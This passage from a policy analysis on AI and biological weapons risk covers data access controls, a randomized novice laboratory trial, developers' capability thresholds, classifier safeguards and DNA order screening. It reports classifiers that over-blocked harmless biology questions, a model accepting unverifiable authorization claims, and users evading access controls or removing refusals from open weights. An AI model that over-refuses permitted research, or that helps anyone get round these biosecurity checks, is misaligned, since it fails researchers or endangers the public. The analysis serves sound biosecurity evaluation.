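The argument for acting early is strong because a government can lift an unnecessary restriction but can't recall a file that thousands of people have copied. Epoch AI's findings also support the focus on data. It judged that progress in biological AI depends more on the availability and quality of data than on computing power, and the largest biological training runs it found used about a hundredth of the computing power of leading general-purpose ones. MITRE listed computing power among the chokepoints in 2024, but controlling it now looks like a poor way to restrict biological tools.

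The main objections concern open science. Researchers share data so others can check and build on their results, and data on dangerous viruses also help vaccine developers. The Academies study recommended that the United States collect more biological data in forms AI can use, while watching for datasets that pose risks. The Trump administration's Genesis Mission, announced in late 2025, aims to train AI on very large scientific datasets. Each new collection could help medicine but also reduce the data limits that made the Academies' conclusion reassuring.

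*Would data access controls have slowed the COVID-19 response?* (2026), a blog post by a University of Virginia researcher, suggests that the proposed scheme might have restricted some of the early studies of how the new coronavirus worked. Scientists shared the first genome of the virus openly on 10 January 2020. Laboratories around the world began these studies within weeks, and vaccine makers were using the results before the World Health Organization declared a pandemic in March.

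Bloomfield and colleagues had foreseen this and suggested that expert panels could lift restrictions during an outbreak. But in January 2020 nobody knew how far the virus would spread, so a panel would have had to decide while the case for an exception was still unclear, and it might not have been set up yet. The blog post's author praises the scheme but identifies this as a serious practical problem. An exception that takes effect automatically when an outbreak begins, with a review afterwards, would probably work better than one that needs a panel's approval first.

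A letter published by Third World Network, an advocacy organization, criticizes opposition to making users register before they open pathogen databases. The letter argues that open science doesn't rule out such controls, and that UNESCO's 2021 recommendation on open science requires governments to prevent or reduce harm from scientific applications. Registration is a fairly mild measure, since anyone willing to give a name can still get the data. It would therefore deter a careless or impulsive person more than a state, which could register under a false identity or have a real scientist register.

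Jaime Yassif of the Nuclear Threat Initiative supports tiered access but says it is still unclear whether controls should cover only data linked to human pathogens or a broader range. Narrower controls would hinder science less, but a model might learn something useful from data just outside them. Axios' *A roadmap for safeguarding against AI bioweapons* (2026) describes an August RAND report that recommended nine measures, including protecting tools and datasets that also contribute to medical advances.

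The Frontier Model Forum also cautioned that capable agents might help people recover some of what developers had deliberately left out of a tool. If so, data controls would delay the risk but not permanently remove it. The controls would also be most effective for data that scientists have not yet produced, because copies of older datasets are already circulating, including in countries that might never adopt the scheme.

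## A laboratory trial of AI help for novices

The best models of mid-2025 outscored most specialists on written virology tests, but it was unclear whether they would help a beginner do more in a laboratory than a search engine would. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reported the largest public experiment on that question. It found no significant difference on its main measure between beginners with a model and beginners with a search engine, but so few people in either group succeeded that the experiment could easily have missed a real benefit.

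### How the trial worked

Active Site, a research nonprofit in Cambridge, Massachusetts, ran the trial for eight weeks between June and August 2025. It recruited 153 people with no more than two weeks' experience of the main laboratory methods involved. Most were undergraduates, and half came from biological fields, so not all were new to the subject.

The researchers randomly assigned 77 participants to use the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. The other 76 could use only the internet, with AI tools blocked. Everyone had taken four hours of training in how to use AI models. The models ran without safety classifiers, the automatic filters that block dangerous requests, so those filters can't explain the result.

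Participants attempted five tasks that together model the work of producing a virus from genetic material. They worked alone in an equipped laboratory for up to 39 four-hour sessions, and staff taught them only safety. The scientists who judged their samples did not know which group each sample came from. Before the trial began, the researchers registered their main measure, which was whether a participant completed all three "core" tasks. This kept them from choosing a more striking measure after seeing the data.

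The Frontier Model Forum helped fund the trial, which is a possible conflict of interest because its members benefit from reassuring results. According to Hong and colleagues, the funders advised on the design but had no authority over it. The blinding and early registration also left little room for a funder's preferences to affect the main result.

### What the participants achieved

Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2 percent) completed the core tasks, compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6 percent).

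The secondary results were somewhat better for AI. The AI group had a higher success rate on four of the five tasks. The gap was widest in cell culture (keeping living cells growing in the laboratory), where 68.8 percent of the AI group succeeded, compared with 55.3 percent of the control group. That difference fell just short of the usual standard for statistical significance. The AI group also finished this task about six days sooner.

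Among the 128 people who attended nearly all the sessions, the gap in cell culture was wider, at 79.7 percent against 62.5 percent, and statistically significant. This comparison needs some caution because leaving out people who stopped coming can undo the balance that random assignment creates, although the two groups lost almost the same number. The researchers also tested several tasks, which made it more likely that one would show a significant difference by chance.

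Hong and colleagues then divided the tasks into 22 smaller steps, and the AI group had a higher completion rate on 21 of them. These 21 results are weaker evidence than they appear because they are not independent. A person must pass the earlier steps to reach a later one, so an early lead carries forward.

Finally, the researchers combined data from all the tasks in one statistical model and estimated that AI multiplies a novice's success rate on a typical task of this kind by about 1.4, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. The best guess is therefore a modest benefit, but there may be none. They chose this analysis after seeing the results, so it is weaker evidence than the measure they had registered in advance.

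### Why the main result does not prove that AI had no effect

The AI group did slightly worse on the main measure, with four people finishing compared with five in the other group. Two more finishers would have put the AI group ahead.

The AI group's completion rate was 0.79 times that of the internet group. The 95 percent confidence interval, the range of true ratios reasonably compatible with the data, ran from 0.24 to 2.62. A ratio of 1 would mean AI made no difference. If 6.6 percent is the true rate for novices with only the internet, the interval corresponds to a rate of about 1.6 to 17 percent for novices with AI. The data are compatible both with AI seriously hindering novices and with AI more than doubling their chances.

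The trial's P value was 0.759, which means that if AI had no effect, about three in four trials like this one would produce a result at least as favorable to AI by chance. It does not mean there is a 76 percent chance that AI has no effect. The result is unsurprising if AI does nothing, and it may also be fairly unsurprising if AI helps a little.

A trial's statistical power is its chance of detecting a real effect. Hong and colleagues calculated that if AI doubled the odds of completing the core tasks, raising the completion rate from 6.6 percent to about 12 percent, a trial of this size would have had about a 36 percent chance of detecting it. If AI tripled the odds, raising the rate to about 17 percent, the power would have been 73 percent.

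The researchers had planned for much higher statistical power, but their plan assumed that far more people would finish. The biologists and experienced forecasters who predicted the outcome in a companion study also expected far more people to finish.

| Completion of the core tasks | Internet only | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| Assumed in planning the trial | 18.8% | 40.4% |
| Predicted by experts and forecasters | 12.0% | 27.0% |
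| Observed | 6.6% | 5.2% |

Luca Righetti, a co-author, wrote in a post for METR (2026), which evaluates AI models, that the result surprised most of these experts and led several people to lower their estimates of current risk somewhat. That seems reasonable, but the table shows that the forecasters mostly underestimated how hard the work is. They expected AI to multiply the completion rate by 2.25, which is still inside the confidence interval. Their prediction that 27 percent of AI users would finish was much further off. Even if AI does double a novice's chances, about seven in eight novices would still fail under these conditions.

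The word "uplift" can make such results harder to interpret. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) avoids it as a main label because it implies an improvement that the evidence doesn't always support. In this trial, for example, the best single estimate for the main measure was a small decline.

### Why the models did not help more

One explanation is that the participants lacked tacit knowledge, as the MITRE study would have predicted. Some of their reports fit this explanation. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource, ahead of any single AI model, perhaps because video can show techniques that are hard to describe in text. Over the eight weeks, participants with AI became less convinced that it was helping them, while those without it became more convinced that it would have helped.

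But the cell culture results suggest that novices can pick up some tacit knowledge without a teacher or an AI model. Experts had expected that task to be difficult because people usually learn it from a mentor, yet more than half of the internet group managed it. Anthropic's *Why do we take LLMs seriously as a potential source of biorisk?* (2025) describes a much smaller pilot from 2024 that gave weak evidence for the same conclusion. Eight people attempted basic laboratory procedures, some with the company's Claude model and some without. Anthropic saw no sign of uplift, but everyone did surprisingly well, including those with only the internet.

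Another explanation is that the models gave bad advice. In *Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and colleagues, 2026), researchers from RAND and SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, reviewed the participants' laboratory notebooks and conversations with the models. They looked closely at one core task, in which participants had to make some choices on a computer before starting the physical work.

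The notebooks showed that 29 people in the AI group had used an approach that could have worked, and 12 of them, or 41 percent, succeeded in the physical part. The original analysis had suggested that 56 people made the right choices, which put the success rate at about 21 percent and made hands-on skill look like the main obstacle.

This reanalysis weakens the tacit-knowledge explanation, at least for that task, but it does not show that better advice would have raised everyone to 41 percent. The 29 people who chose correctly may have been more careful or more able than the others, and Rodriguez and colleagues acknowledge that those who chose wrongly might have failed in the laboratory anyway.

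A trial done entirely on computers, with no laboratory work, gave a very different result. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, 2026) compared novices with and without AI on eight sets of biology problems. Those with AI were 4.16 times as accurate, with a confidence interval from 2.63 to 6.87. The whole interval is well above 1, so chance is unlikely to explain the difference. But the models often did better alone than novices did with their help, which suggests that the novices either asked poor questions or failed to recognize good answers.

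Together, these studies suggest that mid-2025 models were much better at improving a beginner's answers than a beginner's laboratory results. Tacit knowledge and errors by the models probably each account for part of that gap, but nobody has measured how much.

### Trials of attack planning

Before anyone ran a large laboratory trial, researchers tested whether AI helps people write plans for a biological attack. The best known of these studies is *The Operational Risks of AI in Large-Scale Biological Attacks* (Mouton, Lucas and Guest, 2024), which RAND published in January 2024. According to Walsh (2024) in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, RAND recruited 15 teams of three and gave some of them a chatbot as well as the internet. Expert graders judged none of the plans likely to succeed, and the scores of teams with and without a chatbot did not differ significantly.

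RAND also added a team experienced with chatbots, and its average score was almost double that of the comparable teams. The researchers concluded that who was on a team seemed to matter more than whether it had a chatbot. The study had so few teams that, like the later laboratory trial, it could have missed a moderate effect. It also used models from the summer of 2023, so it is now mainly of historical interest.

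OpenAI ran a similar study at about the same time, with people working individually. It concluded that its GPT-4 model gave "at most a mild uplift in biological threat creation accuracy". Walsh thought this conclusion might overstate the result, because the study tested only whether people could find information. Critics objected to a statistical correction that made the test for significance stricter. Walsh notes that the benefit from the chatbot would have counted as significant without that correction.

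By 2025 some researchers at RAND were much more pessimistic. Brent and McKelvey (2025) argued in *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk* that models could already guide motivated users toward developing biological weapons. They based this on examples of what models could do, which can show that a model gives useful guidance but not how much more it helps a user than a search engine would.

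### The Commission's claim of significant uplift

The Bipartisan Commission on Biodefense wrote in its July 2026 update that controlled trials have shown people with modest scientific backgrounds "produce significantly stronger biological weapons acquisition plans" when they have a leading AI model. This seems to conflict with the laboratory trial, which came out five months earlier.

The Commission gives no source for the sentence, and its endnotes list no uplift trials. When it later calls for more such trials, it cites a written virology test that compares models with experts.

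The closest match is a series of trials that Anthropic described in September 2025. Participants had up to two days to write a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. Some had only the internet, while others also had Claude with its safeguards removed. Anthropic reported that people using its Claude 4 models, especially Claude Opus 4, received much higher scores and made substantially fewer critical errors.

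The speaker list for the Commission's June meeting on AI also suggests that the Commission meant Anthropic's trials. Atlantic Council's *Pandora’s prompt* (2026), which announced the meeting, lists one speaker from Anthropic, one from OpenAI and a former specialist at the consulting firm Deloitte. Deloitte graded the plans in Anthropic's trials, according to Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Human uplift trials* (2025). None of this proves that the Commission meant those trials, but no other published trial fits its description as well.

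If it did mean those trials, the results probably differed because of the tasks rather than the models, since the AI group in the laboratory trial could also use Claude Opus 4. Anthropic's participants wrote a plan, which is what a language model does best, and graders scored it without anyone having to carry it out. The laboratory participants had to produce physical samples that passed a test. AI could help someone write a much better plan without making them able to do the work it describes.

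The groups in Anthropic's trials were also small, with eight to ten people each. A trial that small can detect a very large difference but can only roughly measure its size. Anthropic called such text-based trials "imperfect proxies" for real situations, but the Commission's sentence does not include this caution.

Another planning trial, published in the same month as the Commission's update, did not confirm uplift in biology. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026) describes the trial, which tested a pre-release model for Amazon. Non-experts used either the model or a search engine to write plans involving chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, and experts graded the plans without knowing which tool each participant had used. For biology, participants needed at least one college course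 in the life sciences but could not have a degree in the field.

Gupta and colleagues counted an improvement as "material" only if it was statistically significant and large enough to matter. They confirmed material uplift only for radiological weapons, even though plans written with the model sometimes earned ratings equal to expert instruction. Uplift depends on how well people do without AI, so a model can give excellent explanations and still add little if a search engine already leads people to adequate ones.

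As in the laboratory trial, the failure to confirm uplift in biology does not prove that there was no effect. It does mean that the Commission's claim is too general. At least one developer's trials support the claim for written plans, but another developer's trial does not, and the claim does not describe what happened when novices worked in a laboratory.

### Whether the laboratory trial is out of date

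The most serious objection to relying on the laboratory trial is the age of its models. Participants started with models current in June 2025. Four new leading models came out during the trial, and the AI group could use GPT-5 only for about the last two weeks. Most of the group relied on models that are now about a year and a half old, and general-purpose models have improved very quickly since then.

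The SecureBio and RAND reanalysis gives this objection some direct support. Rodriguez and colleagues found that models from 2026 no longer make several of the mistakes that had misled participants and handle badly worded questions much better. Both improvements should especially help novices, who are the least able to spot an error or phrase a precise request. The researchers expect that a new trial could find more uplift.

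Nobody appears to have published a laboratory trial with 2026 models by early December 2026. The recent Amazon study tested planning rather than laboratory work. The best available evidence on laboratory work therefore comes from models that few people would now choose, and it does not prove that current models are safe. Hong and colleagues warn against treating their result as an estimate of the worst case.

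Righetti wrote that this trial cost $1.9 million and took a team of four more than a year, whereas companies often have only days or weeks between finishing a model and preparing its release. He proposes running a trial about every six months to check whether quicker written tests are still accurate. This is a sensible compromise, and adding another model to an existing trial costs relatively little. But the plan works only if a company can still tighten a model's safeguards after release, which it can't do once people have downloaded the model and run it themselves.

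The results for the internet group will stay useful for longer because they give later researchers a baseline, which specialists had disagreed about. They are not entirely reassuring, because five people with almost no laboratory experience completed all the core tasks in eight weeks without any AI.

Those five did not come close to making a weapon, and the conditions helped them. The organizers supplied the laboratory and materials, simplified some of the work and let people do the tasks separately. Someone acting alone would have to arrange the laboratory and materials, do the work without those simplifications and combine the tasks into one process. But that person could also take longer than eight weeks, study at home or ask a friend for help, which the trial did not allow. In its post, METR therefore leaves open whether trials like this one overestimate or underestimate AI's effect in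 the real world.

### Relevance to the February report

The trial has only limited bearing on the warning attributed to the February report. That warning is about using specialized tools to develop or alter biological agents, whereas the participants used chatbots to reproduce established procedures. The trial did not test what a skilled scientist could do with a specialized design tool.

The trial is more informative about the work that follows design. About 94 percent of these novices could not complete a simplified version of the physical work in eight weeks, which supports the view that physical production remains a serious barrier for beginners. The result is much less reassuring about trained biologists, who already have the skills the participants lacked.

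Some of the models' most serious mistakes came in the analysis that participants did on a computer. Hong and colleagues note that newer AI models built for biology make significantly fewer errors in this kind of analysis. A novice whose chatbot could operate these specialized models might therefore get further than the participants did in 2025.

It is uncertain how reliably chatbots can do that. Mueller and Donoughe (2026) reported in *2025 in Review* that AI agents in SecureBio's tests could use protein design tools effectively but were inconsistent over a longer series of steps. Those tests measured the agents alone, not novices relying on them.

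A trial closer to the February warning would give trained biologists specialized design tools and compare them with equally trained biologists who had only ordinary software. Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* suggests extending its method to PhD students and biological design tools. Righetti expects studies of experts to be substantially harder because experts are difficult to recruit, success is harder to define when the work is new, and the research itself could produce dangerous knowledge.

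## Developers' tests and safeguards

A laboratory trial can take more than a year, so AI developers use quicker tests to judge how dangerous a new model is before they release it. Leading developers, including Anthropic and OpenAI, have committed to stronger safeguards for models that reach certain levels of ability, called capability thresholds. After testing each new model, they decide whether it has reached a threshold and choose safeguards to match.

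AI companies in the United States largely make their own decisions about tests and safeguards. Their consultations with federal officials about risk are voluntary, according to *How AI makes biological research more dangerous* (Bettelheim and Owens, 2026). Anthropic publishes its test results and reasoning with each major release, so outsiders can follow how the results led to its safeguards.

### Anthropic's two thresholds

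Anthropic offers its most capable model in two forms. Claude Fable is available to everyone and has strict safeguards on biology and cybersecurity. Claude Mythos is the same model with looser safeguards, for people and organizations that Anthropic has vetted. Claude Opus is a separate line of models.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Mythos 5.1 defines two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. A model reaches the lower one, CB-1, if it can significantly help people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make or obtain a known type of weapon and use it to cause catastrophic damage. It reaches the higher one, CB-2, if it can replace the experts whose scarcity is now the main obstacle to developing a novel weapon. In Anthropic's example, a well-resourced team would normally have to recruit one of a few world-leading specialists, but could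 do the whole job with the model instead.

CB-2 is closer to the warning attributed to the February report, and CB-1 to the fear that AI will help amateurs.

Anthropic says it is difficult to tell with full confidence whether a model has passed CB-1, so it treats its recent models as if they had. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, which came out on 22 September, takes this approach. The decision determines which safeguards the model gets, but does not establish that a science graduate could make a weapon with it.

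### The evidence

Anthropic runs many of its biology tests on a version of the model that was not trained to refuse harmful requests, because refusals would hide what the model can do. This version still refused or did poorly on a small fraction of tasks, but Anthropic did not think this affected its conclusions.

Some of the most important evidence comes from expert "red teaming", in which specialists play the part of an attacker. For Mythos 5.1, specialists in weapons defense, virology and biosecurity developed hypothetical scenarios with the model and rated its help from 0 (nothing beyond a textbook or simple web search) to 4 (rare insights like those of a world-leading expert). The biologists gave it a median score of 2, meaning it saved an expert meaningful time and filled gaps in neighboring fields. No expert has yet given any Claude model a 4.

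Two of the three chemistry experts thought Mythos 5.1 was comparable to a knowledgeable specialist, while the third gave it a 0. With so few raters, replacing one could noticeably change the overall result.

Anthropic also had some of its science fellows attempt a similar exercise. The model contributed a lot to their design work, but graders rated the resulting plans only marginally feasible. The fellows found that they needed their own expertise to ask questions that produced useful answers.

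In another exercise, Frontier Design Group, an outside evaluator, paired five biologists with people skilled at using AI models and gave each team 16 hours to plan how to protect a crop from a hypothetical engineered disease. Two teams had a specialist in plant disease, and three had a general microbiologist. The specialist teams scored slightly higher, but graders could not reliably tell the two kinds of team apart, and the best generalist team beat one of the specialist teams on every measure. Seven of nine participants said they could not have completed the task without the model.

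This is probably the most worrying of the published results for Mythos 5.1, because CB-2 is about whether AI can replace scarce expertise. But five teams is a very small sample, and their specialists were not necessarily among the few world-leading experts CB-2 describes. The teams also wrote plans but did not have to carry them out.

Automated tests are cheaper and easier to repeat. Mythos 5.1 scored 0.81 and 0.87 on two long virology planning tasks, just above the 0.80 that Anthropic considers notable. It scored 0.58 on a virology exam with images, on which human experts averaged about 0.22. But Anthropic plans to retire another of its automated tests because it increasingly doubts that the scores indicate whether a design would work biologically. Good written answers may not lead to success in a laboratory, as the novice trial found.

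For the higher threshold, Anthropic worked with the biotechnology company Dyno Therapeutics on tests of biological design. One test compares the model's work with that of 57 people who apply machine learning to biology. In another, the model predicts how changes to a virus shell used in gene therapy would affect the shell's function. These tasks are safe to study and have measurable answers, but they cover only a small part of what a weapons program would need.

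### Why Anthropic judged that its models were below CB-2

Anthropic concluded that Mythos 5.1 could not replace scarce experts because it produced few novel ideas, showed poor strategic judgment and was bad at gauging how reliable its technical claims were. It also made mistakes that only someone with considerable expertise would catch.

The model's first plan tended to be optimistic, with assurances that practical obstacles were not a problem. The model readily revised the plan when someone challenged it, but a user who did not know what to challenge would carry its errors forward. Reviewers found that some figures were guesses and others were wrong by a factor of ten or more.

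These weaknesses offer some protection, but it isn't dependable. Anthropic says it is working to fix the model's overconfidence, as any developer would, because it also misleads people doing legitimate research. A later model could therefore move toward CB-2 as a side effect of becoming a better scientific assistant.

In June 2026, Anthropic decided that Mythos 5 was below CB-2 but called this "a much less clear judgment than for previous models". It thought Mythos 5 without safeguards could significantly help well-resourced attackers. In the September tests, Opus 5.5 differed only modestly from Mythos 5.1 and did not improve on several of the weaknesses that had kept Mythos 5.1 below CB-2.

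In November Anthropic judged that Mythos 5.2 had not crossed CB-2 either. *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes results from another 16-hour exercise. In a scenario involving bacteriophages (viruses that infect bacteria), 13 of the 16 participants said they could not have finished in time without the model. Graders estimated that reproducing the teams' work without it would have taken 15 working days, up from 8.4 for Opus 5.5. But no team's report has ever scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility, and the model still overestimated how original its ideas were.

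The time estimates suggest that AI helps teams prepare a research plan much faster, but the low feasibility scores suggest that the plans are not very good. Both are graders' opinions, since the teams did not repeat the exercise without AI.

### Whether the tests would catch a sudden advance

Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes detailed commentaries on AI releases, agreed that Mythos 5.2 had probably not crossed CB-2, but he doubted the method. Each model does a little better than the last, and each time Anthropic decides that the improvement is too small to matter. Mowshowitz expects a sudden, large improvement at some point, perhaps because someone finds a way to overcome the models' usual failures, and he is "not convinced" that these tests would reveal it in advance.

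This concern is reasonable because tests before release measure what a model can do with the methods that testers know at the time. If users later find a better way to work with the model, or connect it to better biological tools, its practical ability could increase without any change to the model. A few experts with limited time might easily miss that possibility.

Cybersecurity offers a precedent for a sudden jump in AI capability. An AI safety expert quoted by Chivers warned of "a 'Mythos' moment for AI and Bio", referring to Anthropic's model, which can find weaknesses in software. The analogy is imperfect because a model can test a software attack on a computer within minutes, while biological experiments take materials and time. A similar jump in biology should therefore be somewhat less likely, at least for anything that has to work outside a computer.

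Mowshowitz also wanted Anthropic to specify what higher score would have triggered CB-2. Without a stated score, the company can explain away almost any result after seeing it. A single cutoff would also be flawed, because the available tests only approximate the danger. Anthropic could instead state in advance which combination of findings would change its mind, such as generalist teams repeatedly matching leading specialists on plans that graders consider feasible.

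An outside analysis of the Mythos 5.1 decision, *Review of the CB risk determination*, also agreed with Anthropic's conclusion but criticized how Anthropic reached it. The decision depended mostly on subjective ratings, possibly from fewer than ten experts. The reviewers estimated that the human participants in one automated design test had 2 to 10 times the model's resources. Models often do better on hard problems when they can use more computing power, so the test may have underestimated Mythos 5.1's abilities.

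The reviewers were most concerned that Anthropic had disclosed no independent assessment of biological and chemical risk, although outsiders had examined a near-final version of the model for other dangers. Frontier Design Group had helped with the crop exercise, but an independent assessment would require reviewing all the evidence and reaching a separate conclusion. Three weeks later, Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026) named Frontier Design and METR as outside testers of that model. This doesn't fully answer the criticism, because Anthropic still made the final judgment about biology.

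Anthropic also writes the definitions, and it changed the one for CB-2 in 2026. It described the change as a clarification and said that its earlier arguments would hold under either wording, according to an excerpt published by ConductAtlas, a site that tracks companies' policies. Under the present wording, a model can give capable attackers significant help, as Anthropic thought Mythos 5 could, and still remain below CB-2 because it does not replace the experts they need.

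Anthropic restricted access to some advanced biology on Mythos 5 and later models even though it judged them to be below CB-2, the higher threshold. *Do AI biorisk thresholds need intermediate warning levels* argues that companies should formalize this practice by setting intermediate warning levels based on how far a model reduces particular bottlenecks. That would make gradual progress easier to see, and companies would have to explain why each improvement did or did not call for more protection.

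### OpenAI and the UK AI Security Institute

OpenAI sets its thresholds in its Preparedness Framework. In July 2025, OpenAI's *ChatGPT agent System Card* announced that the company would treat ChatGPT agent, which could browse the web and run code, as having "High" capability in biology and chemistry. OpenAI defined High as the ability to meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm. It had no definitive evidence that the model could do this but turned on the corresponding safeguards as a precaution.

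OpenAI's High threshold, as the company described it then, resembles Anthropic's CB-1. Both are about people without advanced expertise, and both companies applied safeguards before they were sure that a model had reached the threshold. Such announcements therefore do not amount to separate discoveries of dangerous ability. OpenAI's decision is well over a year old, and the company's definitions may have changed.

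OpenAI has continued to include biology in its pre-release tests. ConductAtlas' *OpenAI GPT-5.5 System Card* summarizes the testing of GPT-5.5, which is no longer OpenAI's best model. According to the summary, OpenAI generally relied on the standard version's results to assess GPT-5.5 Pro. This saves time, but the Pro version may succeed at tasks that the standard version fails if it can spend more computing on a problem.

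The UK's AI Security Institute provides a government check on the companies' findings. In its December 2025 results, models scored high on biology questions but had trouble with a genetic design task. This fits Anthropic's account of models that know a great deal but struggle to complete a project. The agreement makes the pattern more credible because the institute has no product to sell. However, those results are a year old, and the institute does not decide whether a company may release a model.

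Some specialists want governments to have a larger role. Tom Inglesby, who directs the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security, told Bettelheim and Owens that the public needs to know someone is reviewing the most powerful US models for serious national security risks. A government reviewer could use classified information about what hostile states are trying to do, which company testers would not normally see. But it would face the same shortage of good tests.

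### How the safeguards work

Training a model to refuse dangerous requests is only one of Anthropic's safeguards. Mythos 5.1 accepted users' unverifiable claims of authorization somewhat more readily than the earlier Opus 5. This is a serious weakness in biology, where a dangerous request can look like ordinary research.

The company therefore adds classifiers, which are separate AI systems that check conversations for risky content. When a classifier flags a biology question on Fable, a less capable Claude model answers instead. Anthropic calls this a "fallback". The company also pays outsiders who find flaws in its safeguards, keeps ways to respond quickly to new flaws, watches for misuse, and protects the model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) from theft. It believes these measures together make the risk of catastrophe low but "still not negligible".

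According to *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Constantin, 2026), Anthropic cited the US intelligence community's 2026 threat assessment on state biological weapons programs in its case for these restrictions. It also said its tests found that Fable 5 could give someone trying to make such a weapon "significant uplift".

### The cost to legitimate researchers

Anthropic made the classifiers very cautious when it launched Fable 5 in June 2026. In *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026), it acknowledged that the classifiers would sometimes catch harmless requests but said that the safeguards triggered in less than 5 percent of sessions on average.

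That average is not very informative for biologists, because most people don't use a chatbot for biology. If, for example, 20 of every 1,000 sessions were about biology, the safeguards could interrupt all 20 and still trigger in only 2 percent of sessions. Constantin reported that Anthropic initially diverted almost all biology questions to a weaker model. Mowshowitz, in *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, called the range of affected questions "sometimes comically" broad.

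Some of the affected users were asking about symptoms or lab results, and some sessions stopped in the middle of a task. In August Anthropic rewrote its classifiers' rules and said this cut biology-related fallbacks by about 85 percent. By its own standards, then, the company could have allowed far more questions before the change. The figure does not show how many of the remaining fallbacks were mistakes, or whether the new rules also let through more requests that are dangerous.

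The August changes mostly helped with everyday questions. Fable 5 continued to block dual-use work in fields such as virology and toxicology, where it is harder to block dangerous work without also blocking useful research. Constantin gives the example of a live vaccine, which scientists can make only by growing the pathogen it protects against. Another example is captopril, a blood pressure drug that came from research on snake venom.

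Anthropic's answer is to identify trustworthy users. Its *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) invites organizations doing beneficial biomedical research to apply for the version with looser safeguards. This is better than using a classifier to infer someone's purpose from a few sentences, but an established university can probably prove its legitimacy more easily than a new company or a small laboratory abroad.

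Checking identities doesn't remove the risk of misuse, since a real scientist can have harmful aims or work for a government that does. According to Bettelheim and Owens, Anthropic reported in September 2026 that it had disrupted five cases of possible support for biological weapons development. It said the cases involved researchers and links to state actors who routinely evade its access controls, but that intent was difficult to determine.

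Anthropic did not take these cases as evidence that an attack was imminent. It argued that companies need information about a user's account and institution, and must keep some data on how people use their models. Fable users must already accept 30 days of data retention, which could discourage some legitimate researchers, particularly those with unpublished results or confidential patient information.

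The cases are more relevant to fears about states and trained insiders than about amateurs. Bettelheim and Owens also describe a survey of more than 100 national security experts, in which respondents said that AI's chief threat was lowering barriers for both less-skilled actors and states.

### Models and tools beyond a company's control

Most of Anthropic's safeguards work only because people use Claude through systems that the company controls. Anthropic can put a classifier between the user and the model, suspend an account, or fix a flaw quickly. A developer that publishes a model's weights gives up these powers, because anyone with suitable computers can run a copy privately and without the classifier. Users can also train the copy further, which may make it less likely to refuse requests.

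Theft matters so much because someone who stole the weights of Mythos could use the model without most of the protections that Anthropic relies on when it calls the risk low.

A company's threshold also applies only to its own models. If Anthropic restricts an ability and another developer publishes a model with the same ability a year later, the restriction has delayed access by a year. Governments and laboratories could use that year to improve their defenses, but after that the safeguard would do little to stop a determined person.

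Specialized biological tools from universities present a similar problem. Epoch AI found documented safeguards for very few of them, though many need none. A small research group that builds one of the dangerous minority is unlikely to have staff to test for misuse, monitor users or respond to incidents. According to Bettelheim and Owens, university researchers have warned that developers often release new biological models without even basic safety assessments.

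Companies can limit how their own AI agents use such tools, but they can't stop a trained biologist from running the tools directly. A design from a public model or an academic tool may therefore face no safeguards until someone tries to make it, and a company that sells DNA may be the first outsider able to notice it.

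## Federal rules on synthetic DNA and high-risk research

In 2026 the White House issued two policies that apply once someone has a design and wants to make it. The July policy covers dangerous experiments, and the November policy covers orders for synthetic DNA and RNA. Neither regulates AI models, and the government enforces both mainly through its power to withhold research money.

The government relies on funding conditions partly because it has few other legal tools. According to the Congressional Research Service, no single federal law governs biosafety and biosecurity as a whole. Legal penalties come mainly from the Federal Select Agent Program, which covers only certain biological agents and toxins.

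### Why DNA orders are a point of control

Biologists who want to test an AI-designed sequence often order the DNA or RNA from a supplier, but some laboratories make DNA themselves with a benchtop synthesizer.

A check at this stage works whether the design was made with a chatbot, a university's design tool or no AI at all. It also happens before a physical agent exists. Suppliers are easier to regulate than computers that can run a model because there are far fewer of them.

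Suppliers that screen orders compare them with "sequences of concern", which are stretches of genetic material linked to dangerous pathogens or toxins. They also check that customers are who they claim to be and have a legitimate use for the material. The customer check matters because matching orders are often legitimate. A vaccine developer may need part of a dangerous virus, and a supplier can reasonably fill that order while refusing the same one from an unknown customer who can't explain it.

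Screening can cause delays even when it catches every harmful order. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose a supplier receives 100,000 orders a year, one of them from someone with harmful intentions. If its software flags 1 percent of orders, including the harmful one, staff must review 1,000 orders to find it, and 999 honest customers may have to wait.

Research published in 2025 found that some AI-designed proteins could pass the screening then in use, and suppliers later improved it. Screening software therefore needs regular testing. Suppliers' records matter too, because investigators can use them to trace an order found to be dangerous after it has shipped.

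### The 2024 framework and its replacement

US screening of synthetic DNA orders was voluntary for most of its history. *The Evolution of the United States Nucleic Acid Screening Policies* (Epstein, Williams and Sharkey, 2026) traces it to 2002, when scientists chemically synthesized poliovirus, and describes the practices that followed as a series of reactive steps by companies and the government. Private developers wrote the first screening software in the mid-2000s. In 2009 suppliers formed the International Gene Synthesis Consortium, whose members promise to screen orders, and in 2010 the Department of Health and Human Services added voluntary guidelines.

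About 80 percent of the industry had joined the consortium by the time of the 2024 framework, according to a podcast transcript on Podchaser. The rest had a financial reason to stay out. Some suppliers skip screening to save money, which puts companies that pay for it at a disadvantage (Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security, 2025).

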